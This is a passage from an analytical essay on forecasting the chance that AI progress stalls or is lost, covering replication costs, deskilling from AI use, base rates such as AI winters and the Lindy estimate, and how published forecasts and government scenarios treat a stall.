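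On smooth loss curves, the best AI model scored 0.66, barely better than the 0.62 of a program that only extended the curve. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.43 and the program scored 0.13. About a third of the strongest model's advantage on reward curves came from reading the description and code, which suggests that it had learned something about how design choices affect training. Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model with 9 billion weights on public runs, and it matched the best large model on loss curves but not on reward curves.

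Public training logs are therefore a partial written record of a skill that used to exist only in people's heads, and a model trained on them can be copied like any other file. NNSA had nothing like this for Fogbank. But no method, AI or otherwise, could reliably predict which runs would fail, and an experienced engineer is probably most useful before a run fails. The largest laboratories also keep their logs secret, and lessons from small public runs may not apply to runs many times larger.

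Few organisations get to practise training AI at the largest scale. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that a new Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even so, no single company's failure would end frontier training. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, six companies were in the top tier of a leaderboard based on human votes, two of them Chinese. Sixth-placed DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic, so voters would prefer DeepSeek's answer to Anthropic's about 39 per cent of the time.

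The break-up of a laboratory can prevent future inventions without erasing past ones. Between 1945 and 1980, Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, produced the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system. AI Impacts notes that the lab's research community fragmented after an antitrust case broke up the parent company in the 1980s. Other companies kept making transistors, but some inventions the lab would have produced later may never have happened.

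### The falling cost of making it again

A lost AI capability quickly becomes cheaper to replace as long as research continues. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The cost falls fastest when a score is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later.

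Other estimates of the price decline are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at 5- to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a quality-adjusted price index and found that prices fell by about half each year (0.73 log points). This may differ from Roodman and Bye's estimate partly because Zhu tracks prices across the whole market, while they track the cheapest way to reach a given score. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because the amount of text reasoning models used per task grew faster than the price of text fell.

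These are all costs of running models, but a lost model would have to be trained again. The forum post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues that the cost of matching an existing model is falling extremely fast. A critic in the comments accepted 16- to 26-fold a year as reasonable for benchmark scores but thought it overstated the real improvement in methods. Combining Belrose's assumption about the price of computing with Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for image recognition gives a much more cautious figure, with training costs falling about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $30 million after one year and under $3 million after three.

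Roodman and Bye found that the price of AI had fallen six times as fast as the price of compute, so most of the fall must have come from better models and methods, and from competition. Those gains would stop if researchers stopped working. The cost of rebuilding a model would then stay flat for a while, and rise as chips failed and people forgot how to build models.

### When people stop practising

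If AI became unavailable, people would have to do its work themselves, and several recent studies suggest that relying on it makes them worse at that work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports randomised experiments in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those with AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average were not significantly faster. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* adds that developers who asked the AI to explain its code did much better than those who left everything to it. It also notes that the sample was small and that the test came immediately afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the gap lasts.

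Shorter exposure may also have an effect. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* describes experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people solved mathematics or reading problems with AI help and then had to continue without it. They got fewer answers right and skipped more questions than people who had never had help.

Evidence from classrooms covers a longer period. A June 2026 study by Rismanchian and colleagues, summarised in FutureEd's *From the Field*, examined supervised mathematics placement tests. Students answered about 80 per cent of word problems correctly before ChatGPT appeared and about 60 per cent afterwards. Scores on graphing problems, which the AI was less able to do for them, did not fall. The pandemic is an unlikely explanation, because a general loss of learning should have lowered both scores.

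Experienced professionals can lose skill too. The AI company TinyFish describes a study of nearly 1,500 colonoscopies at four Polish centres. Before doctors routinely used AI to spot growths, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. After they got used to the AI, the rate in examinations without it was 22.4 per cent. The study compared different patients at different times, so some of the fall could have another cause.

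These are declines in individual skill, and a skill is lost only when nobody is left to teach it. According to The Next Web, Ford has been rehiring engineers to fix its AI systems' mistakes, which is possible only while such engineers exist. Fewer people are now training for similar work. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026) reports that US undergraduate enrolment in computer science fell by more than 12 per cent that autumn, and graduate enrolment by 27 per cent over two years.

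The drop in the number of learners may not matter much by itself. In Henrich's model, losing 27 per cent of learners lowers the change in skill per generation by only about 0.3β. If students learn less because AI does their exercises, that would affect the model's other term, α, and could matter more.

Theoretical computer scientists are already dealing with results that their authors may not understand. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI, and as good as papers at major conferences, is becoming more frequent. The committee of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Such a proof is the reverse of Fogbank, because it has a written record but nobody with the skill. Someone could still learn the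 proof from the text, though that takes longer than asking an author who understands it. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the committee therefore limits authors to five submissions each and requires every paper to come with a video of an author explaining the work.

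## Which base rates to use for AI

A pause in AI progress is far more likely than the loss of AI itself, so no single figure can express the chance that AI will stall or regress. A forecaster has to choose which event to forecast, then look for counts of similar events in the past. In the table, a *trend-year* is one year of progress at the present trend.

| Question about AI | Past cases that bear on it | Estimate |
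|---|---|---|
| Will the best performance stop rising for five years or more? | AI Impacts' eleven performance series | 3.9% a year, or 18% within five years |
| Will it stop rising for ten years or more? | The same series | 2.9% a year, or 13% within five years |
| Will it stop before AI gains a capability four trend-years away? | The same series | 14% |
| Will AI be no cheaper in ten years than it is now? | Solar modules, in Farmer and Lafond's cost model | 8% |
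| Will people lose the ability to make or run AI? | Nobody has counted | No rate |

Eight of the eleven series are records, and a record can't get worse, so the AI Impacts list gives no rate for reversals. Solar module prices are a rough substitute, but they probably overstate the risk of reversal for AI. They were falling by about a tenth a year, while the lowest price of a given AI benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, so only an enormous shock could cancel ten years of AI price declines.

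Forecasters cannot calculate a base rate for the loss of a skill, because nobody has counted the skills that people kept. They have to reason from how AI could be lost, and the many copies of open models make such a loss very unlikely within a decade.

Even the best-supported figure depends on which past cases are included. Leaving out the decade from 1933 to 1943 lowers the hazard rate to 2.4 per cent a year and the five-year chance of a stall to 11 per cent. That exclusion would suit someone who is sure that no depression or great war is coming, but not someone who worries about a war over Taiwan.

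### AI's own record

The most obvious alternative is the rate at which AI itself has stalled. Researchers date the field from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College and usually say its funding has collapsed twice since. If the two AI winters took up about 15 of the 70 years since that meeting, AI stalled twice in 55 years of growth. That implies a 3.6 per cent chance of a stall each year, or 17 per cent within five years, almost the same as the rate from the eleven series.

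The agreement is partly luck. Haigh argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s, only a single slump that began in the late 1980s and lasted about two decades. One slump in 50 years of growth implies a 2 per cent chance of another each year, and 10 per cent within five years. Even if both winters count, two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. They are consistent with anything from 0.4 to 13 per cent a year, or 2 to 48 per cent over five years.

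The AI winters are also defined by drops in funding and interest, not by how well the best systems performed. IBM kept improving speech recognition after the Defense Department stopped funding research on it. So the winters are better evidence about whether investors will leave than about whether AI will stop improving. They may mislead even about investors, because AI now has far more paying customers.

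### The Lindy estimate

The *Lindy estimate* uses nothing except the age of the trend. Let a be the age and T the trend's total lifetime, which nobody knows yet. A forecaster with no other information can treat the present as a random moment in that lifetime, so the fraction already over, a/T, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least t more years if T is at least a + t, which is the same as a/T being at most a/(a + t). The chance of that is simply a/(a + t). Therefore

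chance that the trend ends within t years = t / (a + t)

Astral Codex Ten applies the rule to AI, taking 2019 as the usual but somewhat arbitrary start of the era of scaling. With a = 7 years, the chance that the trend ends is 2/9 (22 per cent) within two years and 5/12 (42 per cent) within five. The five-year figure is more than twice the one from the eleven series.

Astral Codex Ten describes the rule as a process continuing "on average" for about as long as it already has. That is true only of the median. When t equals a, the formula gives exactly one half, so the trend has an even chance of lasting another seven years. The mean is different. To find the average time remaining, add up the chance that the trend is still running at each future date:

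average years remaining, counted up to year t = a × ln(1 + t/a)

For a seven-year-old trend, the Lindy estimate gives an average remaining life of 19 years if the count stops after a century and 35 if it stops after a thousand years. The average keeps growing as the cutoff moves later, because the formula leaves a small chance of extremely long survival. A forecaster who needs an average, for instance to compare the costs of two policies, has to take a cutoff from another source.

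The formula also implies a hazard rate of 1/(a + t), which falls with age. A seven-year-old trend has a hazard of 14 per cent a year now and 8 per cent a year if it survives another five years. By contrast, a constant hazard of 3.9 per cent is the same for a one-year-old trend as for a fifty-year-old one.

Everything depends on when the trend began, and the history of AI offers several dates.

| Start of the trend | Age in late 2026 | Chance of ending within five years |
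|---|---|---|
| Founding of the field, 1956 | 70 years | 7% |
| Deep learning takes off, 2012 | 14 years | 26% |
| Scaling of language models, 2019 | 7 years | 42% |
| First widely known reasoning model, 2024 | 2 years | 71% |

The estimated chance of a stall depends heavily on the start date the forecaster picks. Starting in 1956 is hard to defend because the field has slumped at least once since then. Starting in 2024 treats a new method as a new trend, although METR's time horizons kept rising through the change. The remaining start dates, 2012 and 2019, give a chance of between a quarter and two-fifths.

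The assumption that we observe the trend at a random moment is shaky too. A reader commenting on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that more people care about AI's timing near the end of the process than at its start. If their number grows exponentially, the typical one lives only one doubling before the end. The comment is about the arrival of human-level AI, but the same reasoning applies to a stall. If interest in AI doubled every two years until progress stopped, a typical onlooker would have about two years of progress left. But interest might keep growing after a stall, in which case the typical onlooker would arrive after the trend had ended.

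### Davidson's objection to knowing nothing

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, faced a similar problem in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe if they knew only that researchers had been trying to build it since 1956 without success.

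"Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines" starts with Laplace's rule of succession: if something has happened on all N occasions so far, the chance that it happens next time is (N + 1)/(N + 2). Applied to the 64 years without AGI from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives a 1/66 chance that AGI arrives in the next year and about a 20 per cent chance that it arrives by 2036.

Davidson rejected this because the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year, when N is zero, so someone at the Dartmouth meeting in 1956 should have thought AGI as likely as not by 1957. He replaced the 50 per cent with a *first-trial probability* taken from comparable projects, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He favoured a value between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18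 per cent. The result rose two- to fourfold when he counted trials in researchers' working years or in compute, because both were growing fast and so more trials lay ahead.

His method corrects the Lindy estimate as well. Suppose the first-trial probability of a stall is 1/X. Under the version of the rule that Davidson prefers, this means that about half of all such trends end within their first X years. After a years without a stall,

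chance of a stall within t years = t / (X − 1 + a + t)

Setting X to 1 gives the Lindy estimate, which amounts to assuming that every new trend will stop in its first year. Setting it to 2 gives Laplace's rule and a 38 per cent chance that the AI trend stops within five years. Past trends lasted much longer than either setting implies. At the hazard rate from the eleven series, half of all trends stop within about 18 years, and setting X to 18 lowers the five-year chance for AI to 5/29, or 17 per cent. The high Lindy figure therefore depends on ignoring how long other trends have lasted.

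A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of Davidson's method, called it "useless" because nobody can say what a first trial is. That objection is fair for AGI, because the choice of a first year of serious work is subjective and nobody has counted comparable successes. It is weaker for stalls, which AI Impacts has at least counted. Davidson's 8 per cent is also a starting point from 2021, based only on effort and the absence of AGI. He meant people to adjust it for other evidence, and the five years of rapid progress since then provide a good deal of it.

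### Combining the estimates

The average of the three five-year figures (18 per cent from the eleven series, 17 from the AI winters and 42 from Lindy) is 26 per cent. Weighting them equally is hard to justify, however, because some of the rules have performed better than others so far.

Davidson handled competing rules by giving less weight to those under which the observed record was unlikely. Applying this method here means using Laplace's rule in place of Lindy, because Lindy gives a new trend no chance of surviving. Under a hazard of 3.9 per cent a year, the AI trend had a 76 per cent chance of lasting its first seven years. The chance was 78 per cent under the winter rate and one in eight under Laplace's rule. Multiplying equal starting weights by these chances leaves Laplace's rule with under a tenth of the total weight, and the combined chance of a stall within five years falls to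 19 per cent.

That adjustment goes somewhat too far. People ask about AI because its trend survived, and they don't write forecasts about trends that ended in their second year. The AI Impacts list also leaves out short-lived trends, since its shortest period of progress is five years. The adjustment to Laplace's rule should therefore be smaller, which puts the chance over five years between 19 and 26 per cent. A fifth to a quarter is about as precise as the evidence allows.

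### Reaching a capability before the trend stops

Most people who worry about a stall want to know whether AI will reach some particular ability first. At the hazard rate from the eleven series, AI has an 86 per cent chance (e^(−0.039 × 4)) of reaching an ability four trend-years away without a stall. The Lindy estimate gives 64 per cent (7/11), and an equal mixture of these two and the winter rate gives 79 per cent.

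How long the trend must last to reach a given time horizon depends on its pace. METR's 50 per cent time horizon for the best model was about 40 hours in November 2026. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, it would reach about 4,600 hours in four years, or a little over two years of full-time work. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would get there in two years, and the chance of doing so without a stall rises to 92 per cent by the hazard rate and 77 per cent by Lindy.

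A stall need not be permanent, so the remaining probability moves to later dates. The plateaus on the AI Impacts list averaged 21 years. Suppose that a stalled AI trend has a constant chance of restarting each year, so that stalls last 21 years on average, and that progress then resumes at its old pace without catching up. If p is the chance of no stall, the chance that the ability has arrived by year T, for any T from 4 onwards, is

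1 − (1 − p) × e^(−(T − 4)/21)

This leaves out second stalls and any speeding up of the trend.

| | Hazard rate of 3.9% a year | Lindy estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived after 4 years | 86% | 64% |
| Arrived after 10 years | 89% | 73% |
| Arrived after 25 years | 95% | 87% |
| Arrived after 50 years | 98% | 96% |
| Median arrival | Year 4 | Year 4 |
| Average arrival | Year 7 | Year 12 |
| Date by which arrival is 90% likely | Year 12 | Year 31 |

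The possibility of a stall lengthens the tail of a forecast without moving its median. Most of the probability sits at year 4, very little falls in the years just after it, and the rest is spread thinly over decades. Allowing for a stall by pushing the whole forecast back, say from year 4 to year 7, gives the right average but the wrong probability for nearly every date. The new forecast is three years too late in the most likely case and still doesn't account for a delay of 30 years.

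The length of a stall matters as much as its probability. The AI winters lasted perhaps eight years each. If stalls last that long on average, the year by which the ability is 90 per cent likely to have arrived moves up from year 31 to year 14 under Lindy, and from year 12 to year 7 at the lower hazard rate. A slowdown is milder than a stall. If progress fell to a third of its previous pace after two years, which is about the worst effect to expect from a ceiling on spending, the ability would arrive in year 8.

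### When to leave the base rate

Base rates are for forecasters who don't know what drives a trend, and Astral Codex Ten agrees that understanding the process is better where possible. An epidemiologist, for example, estimates how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it, rather than relying on how long past epidemics lasted.

Forecasters know a good deal about AI's inputs for the next few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment, found it technically feasible for compute, data and algorithmic improvements to keep growing exponentially until about 2030. Its compute figures are not quite consistent. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate the runs of 2030 would be roughly 3,000 times larger than those of 2025. But the report describes 125-fold growth, or about 2.6-fold a year,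 as possible without hitting hard limits, so even the optimistic reading allows for some slowing.

Knowing about investment plans changes the estimated timing of a stall more than its overall likelihood. Companies have already ordered the chips and started the buildings for the next two or three years, but spending can't keep doubling much beyond 2030. A forecaster might reasonably assume a 2 per cent annual risk of a stall for three years and 8 per cent after that. The chance of a stall within five years is then 20 per cent, close to the 18 per cent from a constant annual risk of 4 per cent. But for an ability that AI would reach in two years on the current trend, the chance of getting there without a stall rises from 92 to 96 per cent.

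A ceiling is another good reason to depart from the base rate, if there is evidence for it besides the shape of the curve. Temperature limits the efficiency of steam plants, and spending on AI can't exceed the size of the economy. Nobody has found a comparable limit for what AI models can do. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues inferred a ceiling solely from an S-curve they had fitted, and a new model passed it within weeks.

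The base rate also stops applying when the cause of progress changes. If China blockaded Taiwan next year, 3.9 per cent would no longer be a sensible estimate. But a change in method is weaker evidence against using the base rate than it seems. When gains from predicting text slowed after GPT-4, developers turned to reinforcement learning and the trend continued. A hazard rate measured on long series already reflects many such changes, so a forecaster who raises it because the current method may stop producing gains is partly double-counting that risk.

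### Multiplying many conditions

Another way to depart from the base rate is to list everything that has to go right. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this for a demanding target, AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is widely used. They estimated the probability of each condition, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

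| Condition, by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
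| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that low odds are "by construction", because multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a small number. Ten conditions at 80 per cent each would give only 11 per cent. They defend the method by saying that they conditioned each step on the ones before it and left out no alternative route to the target.

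Their last five conditions are outside causes of a stall, so they provide a check on the base rate. Together they leave a 38 per cent chance that nothing derails AI in the 20 years to 2043, which is equivalent to a constant hazard of 4.9 per cent a year. That is not much above the 3.9 per cent that comes from counting plateaus in tractors, bridges and lasers. They estimated each cause separately, in an essay written to show that AGI is unlikely soon, and they assumed a world close to AGI, where they expected the risks of war and regulation to be higher than usual.

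The total is only 0.4 per cent mainly because the first five conditions multiply to about 1 per cent, and above all because running costs get only 16 per cent. That figure rests on an estimate that the human brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, which would make 2023 hardware about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, uses 10¹⁵. If he is right, hardware has already closed the gap, the conditions on running costs and chip production become close to certain, and the total rises to about 5 per cent. Also dropping the condition on robots, which many definitions of AGI don't require, raises it to 9 per cent. Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, so the 0.4 per cent depends largely on one guess and is less precise than it looks.

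### Judging by what AI can do now

Erdil mainly criticizes a different habit, forecasting AI from its present abilities. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and a colleague wrote that computers could take over a task only if a programmer could spell out the steps. Deep learning soon proved them wrong. A 2016 Harvard Business Review table of what AI could do left out programming, mathematics, answering questions and making pictures, the abilities people were talking about in 2025.

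Erdil thinks that extending a trend works well for tasks AI can already partly do, and badly for tasks it can't yet do at all. For the second kind he reasons from the brain, which shows that some algorithm can do them with about 10¹⁵ operations a second and 10²⁴ operations of learning. Developers haven't found that algorithm. Erdil supposes that finding it could take anything up to 10⁴⁵ operations, a generous allowance for all the computation evolution might have done, and he treats every power of ten as equally likely. Developers may have used as much as 10³⁰ operations so far and could use a thousand times more by 2030. That would cover three of the fifteen remaining powers of ten, or 20 per cent. He halves this because he has doubts about the model, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030, an estimate he considers conservative.

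Spreading probability evenly over powers of ten assumes the same ignorance about compute that the Lindy estimate assumes about time, and it has the same weakness. If developers had used only 10²⁶ operations by 2025, the low end of his range, the 20 per cent estimate would fall to 16 per cent. A different upper limit would change it much more.

Erdil argues that a plateau in one measure may not be a plateau in AI. METR's time horizon could flatten while models began to do something that nobody had thought to test. Every hazard rate in this area comes from a single measure of one technology, so it overstates the chance that progress as a whole will stop. It is also of little use for estimating the reverse risk, that models keep improving on the measured tasks but barely improve on the valuable ones, which need judgment.

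Fisher and Severini would not expect any of these calculations to settle the argument. They divide people who argue about AI into transformationalists, who expect it to remake society, and sceptics, who don't, and they trace the split to beliefs about history. They also doubt that expert surveys avoid this problem. They note that Nick Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence* relied on polls that drew about two-thirds of their respondents from conferences run by the pollsters. People who answer a survey about AGI probably already think AGI is worth discussing.

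Every estimate here does depend on a view of history, because someone has to decide whether to compare AI with tractors and lasers, with its own two winters, or with nothing at all. These choices produce five-year chances of a stall of 18, 17 and 42 per cent, respectively. People who disagree about the history of technology might therefore still agree that a stall is less likely than not, but too likely to ignore.

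### How current forecasts treat a stall

Few published forecasts give the chance of a stall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about AGI, defined as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of a date before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance of one after 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

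Multiplying the experts' answers gives about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. Ordinary stalls can't explain the 20 per cent who would still be waiting in 2100. The longest plateau on the AI Impacts list lasted 53 years, and if stalls average 21 years, only about one in thirty would last 70. The experts must mostly be allowing for AGI being much harder than it looks, or for the panel never agreeing that it has arrived. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel, the institute had to revise its account of an earlier question after critics objected to similar wording, which asked people to predict what others would come to believe.

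The panel has been too cautious about the near future. Its median expert expected the best 80 per cent time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey had closed. In the institute's separate survey on AI research, some forecasters attributed the data centre boom to a bubble and others expected AI agents to bring in large revenues, so people who make the same forecast can have quite different views about whether the investment will last.

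The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI with a detailed model of compute and research labour, deliberately excludes some stalls from its forecasts. According to its mid-2026 update, the forecasts assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government intervention to slow it. One of its forecasters put the chance of an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human programmers at 60 per cent by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. The model's own estimates were 70 and nearly 90 per cent, which the forecaster lowered because they felt too confident.

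A forecast of what will actually happen has to include the stalls that the model leaves out. The model already covers technical limits, so only stalls with outside causes should be added. If those make up half of the 3.9 per cent hazard, which the cluster of stops around the Second World War makes plausible, the author's 60 per cent estimate falls to about 58 per cent and the 80 per cent estimate to about 76. The correction is small because most of the probability falls in the next few years, which leaves little time for a stall.

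Forecasts of this kind also change faster than any base rate, since a few months of good or bad results can shift a forecast by a year or more but hardly change a rate based on 468 years of progress. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that AI programmer moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that he and his colleagues had moved their forecasts later during 2025.

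Governments and international bodies have mostly preferred scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, but assigns them no probabilities. The nine experts interviewed for the paper mostly expected something between slower and continued progress, but some thought a halt plausible. The case against a halt is that developers will probably find at least some better algorithms by 2030, and further scaling should yield at least some gains.

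In the stalled scenario that Hobbs and colleagues published in February 2026, the best models of 2030 have a 50% chance of completing software tasks about four hours long, double the length for late 2025. That same month, METR estimated this horizon at 12 hours for a new model. A stall could still begin at any time, but it would now leave AI at a much higher level than the scenario describes, so plans based on the scenario would underestimate what a stalled AI can do.

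The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adopted the same four scenarios and gave each a historical parallel. Airliner speeds levelled off around 1960, the discovery of antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, Moore's law held for five decades, and DNA sequencing sped up. These examples show that each path is possible, but not how often technologies follow it. The report gives odds only for acceleration, from a pilot study. Forecasters who specialise in AI put the chance that six years' worth of progress would soon happen in two at 20 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 8 per cent. The specialists' figure is about the same as the base rate for a stall.

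The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. British planners who rely on them have no scenario in which progress stops altogether, though that has roughly a one-in-five chance of happening by the end of 2031.
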